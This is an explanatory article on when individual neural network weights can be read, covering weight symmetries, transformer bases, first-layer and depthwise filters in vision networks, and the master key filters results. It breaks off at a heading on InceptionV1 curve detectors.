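# Reading Individual Neural Network Weights: Where It Works and Why It Rarely Works in Language Models

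## What it means to read a weight

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training procedure sets them without anyone choosing their values, starting with random numbers and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights.

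Reading a weight means working out which property of the input it links to which result, in what direction and how strongly. Anyone with a copy of a network can print a weight's value, but in most trained networks nobody can read a weight picked at random. People have read weights in a few cases: filters that act directly on pixels, connections between curve-detecting neurons in the vision model InceptionV1, the vectors that stand for words in language models, and small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face).

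Reading weights is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into steps that a person can follow. Weights matter to the field because they stay fixed while a unit's activity changes with every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) points out that a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

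### Units, layers and transformers

A network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit holds one number, its activation. In the simplest kind of network, a unit computes its activation by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by the weight on the connection between the two units, adding up the products, and adding another learned number, the bias. Activity in the earlier unit pushes the later unit's activation up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative. The two units that a weight connects are its endpoints. All the weights between two layers form a matrix, with a row for each later unit and a column for each earlier one.

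The sum then passes through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity between them, extra layers would add nothing, because applying two matrices in a row is the same as applying a single matrix, their product. This fact also explains much of the difficulty in reading weights.

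Image networks mostly use convolution filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps 5 by 5, that the network applies at every position in the image, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. In the first layer, each cell of the grid has three weights, one each for red, green and blue. In later layers, each cell has one weight for every channel (type of unit) in the previous layer, often hundreds.

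Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is represented by an embedding, a learned list of numbers, or vector. Language models are usually transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a token embedding, then a series of blocks, then an "unembedding" that converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's position to another's, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary layer of neurons with a nonlinearity. The blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer takes its input from this vector by a linear map and adds its output back in.

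### Three grades of readability

A weight is directly readable if someone who knows what its endpoints mean can infer a checkable fact about the computation from the weight's sign and size. An endpoint's meaning is known when the data defines it or separate tests have established it. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the example of a line of code, y = x + 5, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.

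Some weights are readable as stored, because the data fixes both endpoints. The simplest case is a classifier with no hidden layer (no layer between input and output) that sorts 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits into ten classes. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and ten outputs, one score per digit, which makes 7,840 weights. The score for a class is

score = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

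where x₁ is the brightness of the first pixel and w₁ the weight from that pixel to the class. Suppose the weight from a pixel in the centre to the class "0" is −0.8. Then brightening that pixel by 0.5 lowers the score for "0" by 0.4, whatever the other 783 pixels contain. Anyone can check this by changing the pixel and running the classifier again. The sign is also plausible, since a handwritten zero is empty in the middle. Each weight is in effect a vote by one pixel for or against one class, and the 784 votes for a class, laid out in a square, make a picture of what counts in that digit's favour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the general pattern: a neuron whose weights form a template fires more strongly the better the stimulus matches the template.

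Even these weights can be misread. Classifiers usually convert scores to probabilities by a rule that depends only on the differences between scores, so a pixel's weight for one class matters only relative to its weights for the other classes. Adding 5 to the central pixel's weight for all ten classes would not change any prediction. And if a corner pixel is black in every training image, its brightness is always zero, so plain gradient descent never adjusts its weights from their random starting values. Those weights still show how much lighting up the corner would shift each score, but they contain no information about digits.

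First-layer filters in vision networks come close to this case. Each weight connects a pixel, whose meaning is fixed, to a hidden neuron. The neuron's only inputs are pixels, so the filter as a whole defines what the neuron responds to. Many of these filters are Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one orientation.

Other weights become readable only after someone has worked out what the hidden units at their ends represent. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that individual weights in InceptionV1 became meaningful to them once they understood which features the weights connected. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. If a unit is misidentified, for example as a curve detector when it detects something else, every statement about its weights that relies on that identification is wrong too.

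A last group of weights is readable after a known change of basis. A basis is the set of axes used to express a layer's activations and weights, and the axes used in the file may not make the pattern clear. For example, suppose the weights attached to the inputs 0 to 7 are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. These numbers mean little individually. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, shows that together they form one cycle of a cosine wave, so a single coefficient can replace the whole list. The standard example of such weights comes from networks trained on modular addition.

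Weights can be read in a new basis only if the axes have a known meaning, as the frequencies of a Fourier transform do in a problem about numbers that wrap around. A basis in which the weights look tidy is not enough, because every matrix has one. A standard procedure called the singular value decomposition finds axes for the matrix's inputs and outputs in which every off-diagonal entry is zero.

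### One function, many sets of weights

Most weights fall outside all three grades, and one reason is purely algebraic. Suppose a network applies a matrix W₁ and then a matrix W₂ with no nonlinearity in between. For any invertible matrix R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

because R⁻¹ and R cancel in the middle. One can therefore replace W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂R⁻¹ without changing the function at all. The argument is standard; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives it for rotations, and *Toy Models of Superposition* for linear transformations generally.

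A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to see the effect. Originally, input 1 feeds hidden unit 1, which feeds output 1, and input 2 feeds hidden unit 2, which feeds output 2. Let R be the rotation by about 53 degrees with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

| Connection | Original weight | Weight after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 → hidden 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| input 2 → hidden 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
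| input 1 → hidden 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| input 2 → hidden 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| hidden 1 → output 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| hidden 2 → output 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| hidden 1 → output 2 | 0 | −2.4 |
| hidden 2 → output 2 | 3 | 1.8 |

All eight numbers have changed, but both versions still output (2, 3) for the input (1, 1), and they agree on every other input too. The hidden activations for (1, 1) are (2, 1) in the original and (0.4, 2.2) after the rotation.

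With the weights in the right-hand column, input 1 has no effect on output 2. The path through hidden unit 1 contributes 1.2 × −2.4 = −2.88, the path through hidden unit 2 contributes 1.6 × 1.8 = 2.88, and the two cancel. Someone who noticed the strong negative weight from hidden unit 1 to output 2 might wrongly conclude that input 1, which excites hidden unit 1, suppresses output 2. The product W₂W₁ is the same for every choice of R, and here its entries are 2, 0, 0 and 3. Each entry gives the effect of one input on one output, so a reader can interpret it directly. The eight stored weights have four degrees of freedom that the function does not need, and nothing in training favors setting them in a way that is easy to interpret.

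### What a nonlinearity pins down

If the hidden units have a ReLU, the rotation changes the function the network computes. For the input (1, 2), the original network has hidden activations (2, 2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and outputs (2, 6). After the rotation, the hidden sums are −0.4 and 2.8. The ReLU turns the −0.4 into zero, and the outputs are (2.24, 5.04). The outputs differ because the ReLU acts on each axis separately and the rotation has moved the axes.

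Two kinds of change still leave the network's function the same. One can reorder the hidden neurons, provided that their weights move with them. One can also multiply everything coming into a neuron by a positive number and divide everything going out by the same number, since the ReLU of 10z is ten times the ReLU of z. A negative multiplier fails because the ReLU would then cut off the wrong half of the range. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which matrices are permitted for several nonlinearities. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix is permitted. A ReLU permits only reorderings and positive rescalings, and the smooth S-shaped sigmoid permits only reorderings. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove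 that for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, no other sufficiently regular map preserves the function for every setting of the weights. Each hidden neuron or channel that allows rescaling adds one spare degree of freedom, so in the two-unit example the ReLU reduces the spare degrees of freedom from four to two.

Some networks' weights can change in more ways than this general rule allows without changing what the network computes. For example, if a neuron's sum never rises above zero, the neuron always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value. The results in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggest that networks without this extra freedom become rarer as depth increases and more common as input dimension and width grow together.

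The remaining freedom to rescale a hidden neuron's weights limits what a reader can infer from their size. Positive rescaling can change a weight's size but not its sign. If a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, each outgoing weight looks ten times less important but has the same effect as before. The size of an outgoing weight can therefore be interpreted only together with how active the neuron typically is.

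A privileged basis is one that the architecture treats specially, for instance because a nonlinearity acts on each axis separately. Godfrey and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, to about 87% accuracy and transformed the weights of one layer just before its ReLU. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. Earlier work had also found individual neurons easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues counted interpretable units in larger image models under rotation and found that this advantage disappeared at layers with no activation function on the output.

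However, a privileged basis does not guarantee that individual neurons are interpretable. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues treat it as the minimum for asking whether a single neuron is interpretable, and stress that features often do not line up with neurons even then. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions.

Only some parts of a transformer meet even this minimum. Elhage and colleagues (2021) list tokens, attention patterns, MLP activations and output scores as the vectors with a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, and neither do the queries, keys and values, which are intermediate vectors inside an attention layer. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that one can rotate the weights of a whole language model without changing its output for any input. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity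 and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that inside an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer), the output weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to the value weights. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word order, limits how one can rotate queries and keys without changing the output, but the freedom to transform the value and output weights does not depend on how a model encodes position.

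This severely limits what can be read from individual weights. The embedding, the unembedding and every matrix in the attention and MLP layers have at least one side in the residual stream, so nearly every stored weight in a transformer connects to a coordinate whose axis the architecture leaves arbitrary. Trained models depart somewhat from this picture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which normalises its updates separately for each dimension. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) accepts the same explanation. But a coordinate can be statistically unusual without representing anything a person could name.

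### Obstacles in hidden layers

Hidden weights are hard to read even where the basis is privileged. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions. The instructions contain everything the program does, but in a form made for running it. They were surprised by how seldom researchers look at weights. Pictures of first-layer weights are common, because those weights connect to red, green and blue and display naturally as images, but hardly anyone had inspected weights between hidden layers. *Visualizing Weights* attributes this to three obstacles: unknown endpoints, indirect interactions and scale.

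A weight is hard to read without knowing what the two neurons it connects represent, just as a program is hard to read without variable names. To learn what a neuron represents, Voss and colleagues use feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates the neuron. This helps less when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

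The units of interest are often not in adjacent layers, so they interact only indirectly. InceptionV1, for example, compresses many channels into a narrow intermediate layer before its larger convolutions, and the meaningful relation is between the wide layers on either side. Voss and colleagues multiply the matrices along the path to get a single end-to-end weight. This is the same kind of product as W₂W₁, which transformer researchers call a virtual weight. The method ignores any nonlinearity along the path, so a unit that excites another in some contexts and inhibits it in others can have a weight near zero.

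A single 5 by 5 convolution between two layers of 256 channels contains about 1.6 million weights. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest ones, which leaves many smaller weights unexamined. They do not know how much of the computation depends on those weights, but they suspect, because of polysemantic neurons, that it could be an important part.

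## Reading spatial filters in vision networks

These obstacles mostly don't apply to the filters in a vision network's first layer. Each weight applies directly to pixel values, and there are few enough filters to look at every one. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, has 96 first-layer filters. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights.

To read a filter, one first draws it as a small picture, using the three weights at each position as the red, green and blue values of one pixel. Because brightness cannot be negative, the picture usually shows zero as mid-grey, positive weights as brighter and negative weights as darker. Stretching each filter separately to the full range of brightness makes a filter with tiny weights look as vivid as one with large weights, so a fair display uses one scale for the whole layer.

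The next step is to sort the pictures. In an oriented filter, the three colours have similar weights, so the picture is nearly grey, with light and dark bands running at an angle. In a colour-contrast filter, some colours have positive weights and others have negative weights. Suppose a filter has a weight of +1 for blue and −0.5 each for red and green at every position. A grey patch gives zero because the three contributions cancel. A blue patch gives a positive response, and a yellow patch, which is red plus green, gives a negative one.

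The researchers who catalogued InceptionV1's early layers report that these two types make up most of the first layer in every vision model they have looked at. But the mix depends on the training input. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained on raw colour images without labels, and most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. When the images first went through a Sobel filter, a fixed operation that marks changes in brightness, the learned filters acted like edge detectors.

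### Fitting a Gabor function

"Diagonal bands" is too vague a description to test. A Gabor function, a wave under a bell-shaped envelope, makes it exact:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/(2σₓ²) − y′²/(2σᵧ²)) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

Here x and y are pixel positions, x′ is the distance from the filter's centre in the direction the wave travels, and y′ is the distance perpendicular to that direction.

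| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| A | overall size of the weights |
| x₀, y₀ | position of the centre |
| θ | direction in which the wave travels (the bands lie across it) |
| λ | wavelength, the distance in pixels from one light band to the next |
| φ | phase, the point the wave has reached at the centre |
| σₓ, σᵧ | width of the envelope along and across the wave |

With φ = 0, the filter is even. It has a band in the middle and is symmetric about it, which suits it to thin lines. With φ = −90°, the cosine becomes a sine and the filter is odd, with a light band on one side of the centre and a dark band on the other.

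A single row of an odd filter is enough to see how it responds. Let A = 1, θ = 0, λ = 4 and σₓ = 2, with the centre at zero. At the seven positions from −3 to 3, the middle row of weights is

(0.325, 0, −0.882, 0, 0.882, 0, −0.325)

The 0.882 is exp(−1/8) and the 0.325 is exp(−9/8), and the sine determines the signs and the zeros. A uniform patch gives a response of 0 because the weights sum to zero. A patch with brightness 1 to the right of the centre and 0 elsewhere gives 0.882 − 0.325, or about 0.56, and its mirror image gives −0.56. A striped patch that is bright only at positions −3 and 1, where the weights are positive, gives 1.21. The filter therefore responds more than twice as strongly to stripes of the right spacing as to an edge, although people usually call such a filter an edge detector.

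To fit the function to a real filter, a program adjusts the eight parameters to minimise the squared differences between the function and the weights. The quality of the fit is measured by the correlation between the function's values and the weights. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, did this for a network with 11 convolutional layers that they had trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Its first layer proper has 64 filters of 7 by 7, so each fit replaces 49 weights with eight parameters. Some filters had more complicated shapes, and Bertoni and colleagues kept only the 48 that correlated best with their fitted functions. The average correlation for those 48 was 0.926. Its square is about 0.86, so the function does not account for roughly 14% of the variation in the weights, even in the best-fitting three-quarters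 of the layer.

Their network also began with an unusual extra stage, a single 11 by 11 filter that imitates the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. After training, this filter was round, with a centre and a surround of opposite sign. When they removed it, the next layer contained both oriented and round filters.

A correlation should also be compared with a baseline, because a flexible function fits even random numbers to some extent. By default, the software library PyTorch draws each starting weight independently from a uniform distribution around zero (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023, *The Power of Linear Combinations*), so an untrained filter looks like static. A linear fit with eight free coefficients typically reaches a correlation of around 0.4 with 49 random numbers, and a Gabor fit, which can search for the best wavelength and angle, may do better. Bertoni and colleagues give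 no figure for untrained filters. A correlation of 0.93 is well above what chance would plausibly produce, but one of 0.6 would be hard to interpret without running the same fit on the network's starting weights.

### Precedents in biology and sparse coding

Physiologists described filters like these long before anyone trained one. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described "simple cells" in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar or edge at a particular position and orientation. Such a cell approximately computes a weighted sum over a small region of the image, as a first-layer unit does. By the 1980s, researchers were modelling these weightings with two-dimensional Gabor functions.

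In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that similar shapes can be learned from photographs of nature without any recognition task. Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds each small image patch as a sum of learned patterns and penalises using many patterns at once. The learned patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a narrow range of wavelengths, much like the simple cells.

AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters then made the shapes familiar in machine learning. Its designers had split the network across two graphics processors, and training produced mostly grey, oriented filters on one and mostly coloured filters on the other.

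### Irregular filters and pairs of opposite sign

Most units in InceptionV1's first layer are oriented or colour-contrast filters, but their weights are more irregular than in other models. The researchers who catalogued them say they cannot know why, but guess that the training signal reached the early layers poorly. The network predates the widespread use of the Adam training algorithm and of batch normalisation, which keeps activations in a steady range during training. Both make deep networks much easier to train well.

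In InceptionV1 and other vision models, Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, with the weights of one close to the negative of the other's. If the edge in the seven-weight example above moves one pixel to the right, so that only positions 2 and 3 are bright, the filter's response falls from 0.56 to −0.325, which a ReLU turns into zero. The filter therefore misses an edge with the same orientation and polarity as the one it detected one pixel to the left. A filter with the negated weights responds to the shifted edge with 0.325, so the pair covers both positions, and the next layer can combine them into a detector that tolerates small shifts.

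### Does the task require these filters?

A good Gabor fit establishes what operation a filter carries out on the pixels, but not why the network learned it. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether networks learn such operations because recognising objects requires them, and found strong evidence against this.

They needed a way to compare whole layers of filters. They cut the training images into patches the size of a filter and computed the principal components of the patches: a set of mutually perpendicular patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered by how much the patches vary along each. For natural images these patterns are close to waves, with slowly varying ones first and fine detail last. A layer with K filters w₁ to w_K then has an "energy" along each component,

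eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

which measures how sensitive the layer as a whole is to that pattern. The list of all the eᵢ is the layer's energy profile. Untrained filters have a nearly flat profile. Trained ones respond most to intermediate frequencies and little to very slow or very fast waves.

The table shows the correlations Chowers and Weiss measured between profiles. VGG11 and ResNet18 are standard image networks, and CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Every row except the second is for VGG11.

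| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| After training and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The first layer ends up with almost the same profile even when the network is trained on randomly assigned labels. With random labels, nothing in the images distinguishes one class from another, so no filter is better than another for recognising the classes, and the network can only memorise which image got which label.

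In a second test, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting values and trained everything else on CIFAR-10. For the deeper networks, this made almost no difference to training or validation performance. The later layers had learned to work with random filters, which they could do because the first layer still preserved the information in each patch, at least until the ReLU. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so a patch is 27 numbers. A layer of 64 random filters turns these into 64 weighted sums, from which one could almost always recover the original 27 numbers.

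However, the energy profile can't show whether individual filters are readable, because Chowers and Weiss designed it to stay the same under any rotation of the set of filters. One could therefore rotate a layer of clean Gabor filters into unreadable ones with an identical profile, as with the hidden units in the two-input network earlier. The near-perfect correlations show that trained layers respond to the same frequencies, but the evidence that their individual filters look alike still comes from the pictures.

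### Where the shared profile comes from

Chowers and Weiss explain the profile with a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters and no nonlinearity, it averages the filters' outputs over all positions to make its prediction, and gradient descent trains it to reduce the squared error. If one gathers the constants into c and drops a small term left over from the starting weights, its profile after t training steps is

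eᵢ = c · |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the typical size of the training patches' variation along component i.

Each training step multiplies the remaining error along component i by 1 − ηλᵢ², so the network learns the most strongly varying components first. The weight along each component approaches the correlation between that component and the labels, divided by λᵢ². In real datasets the labels have almost no correlation with any single component, which Chowers and Weiss confirmed for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes. A finite dataset still contains small accidental correlations, with a typical size proportional to λᵢ. Dividing these by λᵢ² gives weights with a typical size proportional to 1/λᵢ. This size doesn't depend on the labels, which is why random labels work as well as true ones.

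Natural images vary most along the slow waves, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. To illustrate the result with made-up numbers, let λ be 2 for a slow wave, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.1 for a fast one, with η = 0.1 and c = 1.

| Training steps | Slow wave | Medium wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

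After 10,000 steps the sensitivity is exactly 1/λ. The filters amplify each frequency in inverse proportion to its strength in the images, so their outputs vary equally at all frequencies. Engineers call this whitening, and it removes the redundancy between neighbouring pixels. After 100 steps the sensitivity to the slow and medium waves has nearly reached 1/λ, but the sensitivity to the fast wave is still far below it, so sensitivity peaks at the medium frequency. Real networks stop training somewhere in this intermediate stage.

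The formula fits real, nonlinear networks well. Its correlation with measured profiles is 0.90 for ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for untrained filters. Chowers and Weiss chose t to give the best fit, so the formula had one adjustable number each time. Their interventions are stronger evidence. When they relabelled CIFAR-10 images by how much energy each had along one component, so that labels and patches were correlated, the agreement between results for true and random labels fell to around zero. When they amplified one component in all the images and left the labels alone, the formula still predicted the new profile. The trained filters also partly whiten the images. The correlation between outputs ten pixels apart is around 0.2, compared with above 0.5 for the raw colour values.

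The theory does not explain the shapes of individual filters. In the linear network, every filter receives the same update at each step, so all of them learn one shared pattern on top of their random starting values. That can account for how strongly a layer responds to each frequency, but not for how the filters in a real first layer come to have many different orientations.

Someone can therefore correctly identify a filter as a vertical edge detector and still be wrong to think that the network had to have one. The frozen-layer test measures whether a network can do without such filters if it trains without them from the start. It does not show that a trained network can still work after losing them, since its later layers have adapted to the filters they have.

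Gavrikov and Keuper took the same idea much further by freezing every spatial filter in a network at random values and training only the rest. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, most of the architectures they tried lost between 3.21 and 8.19 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.34. ResNet-18 lost more because, unlike the other networks, it has no pointwise convolutions after its spatial filters. Pointwise convolutions compute weighted sums of the channels at each position. Filtering an image with filters f and g and adding the results in proportions p and q gives the same output as filtering it once with pf + qg. Trained pointwise weights can therefore combine random filters into a useful one, although normalisation and nonlinearities interfere somewhat.

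To remove that interference, Gavrikov and Keuper built a small network with nothing between the spatial filters and the mixing step. With 128 times the usual number of frozen random filters, it reached 91.89% on CIFAR-10, against 91.60% for the ordinary trained version. Plots of that network's stored filters would show only random noise. The filters it effectively applies are virtual weights, and to see them a reader would have to multiply the stored filters by the mixing weights.

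### Readable filters in deep layers

In ordinary convolutional networks, filters beyond the first few layers look like noise even after training. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled filters from all the layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models and saw no structure in them. Depth alone does not explain this, because they saw clear, repeating patterns all the way to the last layer in networks built from depthwise-separable convolutions.

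An ordinary convolution has a separate spatial filter for every pair of input and output channels, so a 7 by 7 convolution from 96 channels to 96 channels has 9,216 filters and about 450,000 weights. Each output channel sums the results of 96 of these filters, so the same weights handle both spatial filtering and channel mixing. A depthwise-separable convolution does these in two steps. The depthwise step applies one spatial filter to each of the 96 channels, and the pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position. Together, the two steps use about 14,000 weights.

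A deep depthwise filter is readable in a more limited sense than a first-layer one, because its input is a hidden channel and nobody may know what that channel represents. But convolution preserves the layout of the image, so "one step to the left" means the same thing in the twelfth layer as in the first. A reader can therefore tell that a filter subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour without knowing what the values represent.

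To find out how common the patterns were, Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million trained filters for each of two sizes. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each filter as a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding numbers across that range produced a continuous series of filter shapes, which they divided into ten classes by eye. Most of the shapes resemble a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bell curve minus a wider one, so the centre and surround have opposite signs) or its first or second derivative. Some look like crosses.

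In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network with 28 million parameters, 97% of filters matched a shape on the strip. The share was 95% for the original ConvNeXt Tiny, 81% for a HorNet, 79% for a MogaNet and 57% for a ConvMixer. The criterion was generous. A 7 by 7 filter counted as a match if its cosine dissimilarity to some decoded shape was below 0.3, which amounts to a correlation above 0.7. At that threshold, the shape can leave about half the variation in the filter's weights unexplained.

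### The master key filters hypothesis

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond these observations to conjecture that some sets of filters are general for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend towards them whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

They tested this by moving filters between networks. They trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. Shuffling the copied filters at random across layers lowered this only to 86.2%. Using filters from just the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9% again. An influential 2014 experiment on an older type of network had found that copying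 deeper layers hurt performance more, and many researchers had concluded that deep filters are specialised.

Transfers between unrelated datasets also worked. A small ConvNeXt identified cat and dog breeds 9.5 percentage points more accurately with frozen filters from a network trained on food photographs than with frozen filters from a network trained on the pets. The food dataset is about twenty times larger, and Babaiee and colleagues found that filters from larger datasets generally did better, whatever the images showed.

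Successful transfer is weaker evidence than it seems, though. If networks can train well around random filters, they can also train well around transferred filters that aren't special. A more direct test is to change only the filters in a trained network.

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*. They took 50 shapes from the autoencoder's strip and replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with its closest match of the form a·f + b, where f is one of the shapes and a and b are numbers chosen separately for each filter. Then they removed shapes one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. Accuracy held up until about eight were left. A second search around the best remaining shapes produced the final eight.

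Replacing all 6,624 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with scaled and shifted copies of those eight, without retraining, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 76.7%. The largest version, with nearly 50,000 filters, fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. HorNet Tiny, which was not used in the search, fell from 82.3% to 76.0%. With eight random filters instead, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny scored 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A finished network therefore depends on the shapes of its filters, even if a new one might have trained easily without them. The exact selection also matters. Ten shapes taken at equal intervals along the strip, from the same family of patterns, gave ConvNeXt V2 Tiny only 1.0%.

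### Replacing learned filters with formulas

The eight filters were simplified, but they still came from training. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced them with formulas in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*. The formulas are built from Gaussian smoothing and its derivatives, which had been singled out decades earlier in scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to analyse images at different levels of detail.

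Each formula starts from a bell-shaped smoothing filter designed for a pixel grid. The filter's only parameters are its horizontal and vertical widths. Four of the eight filters smooth the image and then subtract neighbouring values, each in a different direction (left, right, above or below). Two others smooth and then take differences symmetrically around the centre, one horizontally and one vertically. These approximate derivatives and look much like odd Gabor filters with one light and one dark band. Another sharpens the image by subtracting a measure of local curvature, and the last only smooths. Lindeberg and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the widths, and matching how far each learned filter's weights spread out from its centre worked best.

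The table shows ImageNet accuracy for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. For the middle column, the researchers changed the filters in a trained network. For the right-hand column, they trained the network with the given filters frozen, except in the first row, where they trained the filters too.

| Depthwise filters | Swapped in, no retraining | Network trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 83.0% (unchanged) | 82.79% |
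| Eight extracted by search | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight from formulas | 65.7% | 82.55% |
| Eight random | 0.1% | – |

In the right-hand column, formulas that a person can write down come within about a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy of 6,624 individually learned filters. Making the widths trainable raised accuracy slightly, to 82.61%. In the middle column, swapping in the formulas lowers accuracy by 17 points, so they only approximate the trained filters, and the network had been relying on some of the detail they leave out. Retraining lets the other weights compensate for the error.

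The result in the right-hand column also depended on learned information. Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to choose which of the eight filters each channel got, and they started the remaining weights from a pretrained model. There is also no matching run with frozen random filters. In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments, most networks with pointwise mixing scored 3 to 8 points lower on ImageNet with random filters, which suggests that the right filter shapes improve accuracy by a few points. But those networks mostly used filters smaller than ConvNeXt's 7 by 7, and learning matters more as filters get larger, so the comparison is loose.

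Of the 6,624 channels in this network, 4,176 (63%) received the plain smoothing filter, which blurs them only slightly. When the filter's width was trainable, it averaged about 0.8 pixels, which gives the nearest neighbouring pixels a little under half the weight of the centre pixel.

### The weights that mix channels

These readings cover a small part of the network. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise filters with 49 weights each, or about 325,000 weights in total. That is just over 1% of its 28 million parameters. Most of the rest are pointwise weights, which nobody has read in this way. A pointwise weight is a single number with no spatial pattern, and it usually connects two hidden channels.

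Babaiee and colleagues also tried their transfer test on the pointwise weights. Accuracy on the food dataset dropped from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the frozen pointwise weights came from a network trained on the same food images. Since accuracy fell even with weights that suited the task, the test cannot show whether pointwise weights are general or specialised. Babaiee and colleagues suspect that the frozen weights had developed together with particular neighbouring weights, and that training the new network failed to recover a matching set.

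The depthwise results still strongly suggest that the missing information, which distinguishes one class from another, is mostly in the 99% of weights outside the spatial filters. A network that identifies cats and dogs can use spatial filters from one trained on food, and shuffling the filters across layers lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. The filters therefore contain very little about what the network recognises.

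## Reading connections between hidden neurons: curve detectors

A weight that mixes channels becomes readable once we know what the channels at both ends represent. Researchers have worked this out most thoroughly for ten neurons in InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they span most orientations. They are in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b, which is close enough to the input that someone can trace every chain of connections back to the pixels. Nobody designed these curve detectors, which developed as InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs.

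### Reading a 5 by 5 slice

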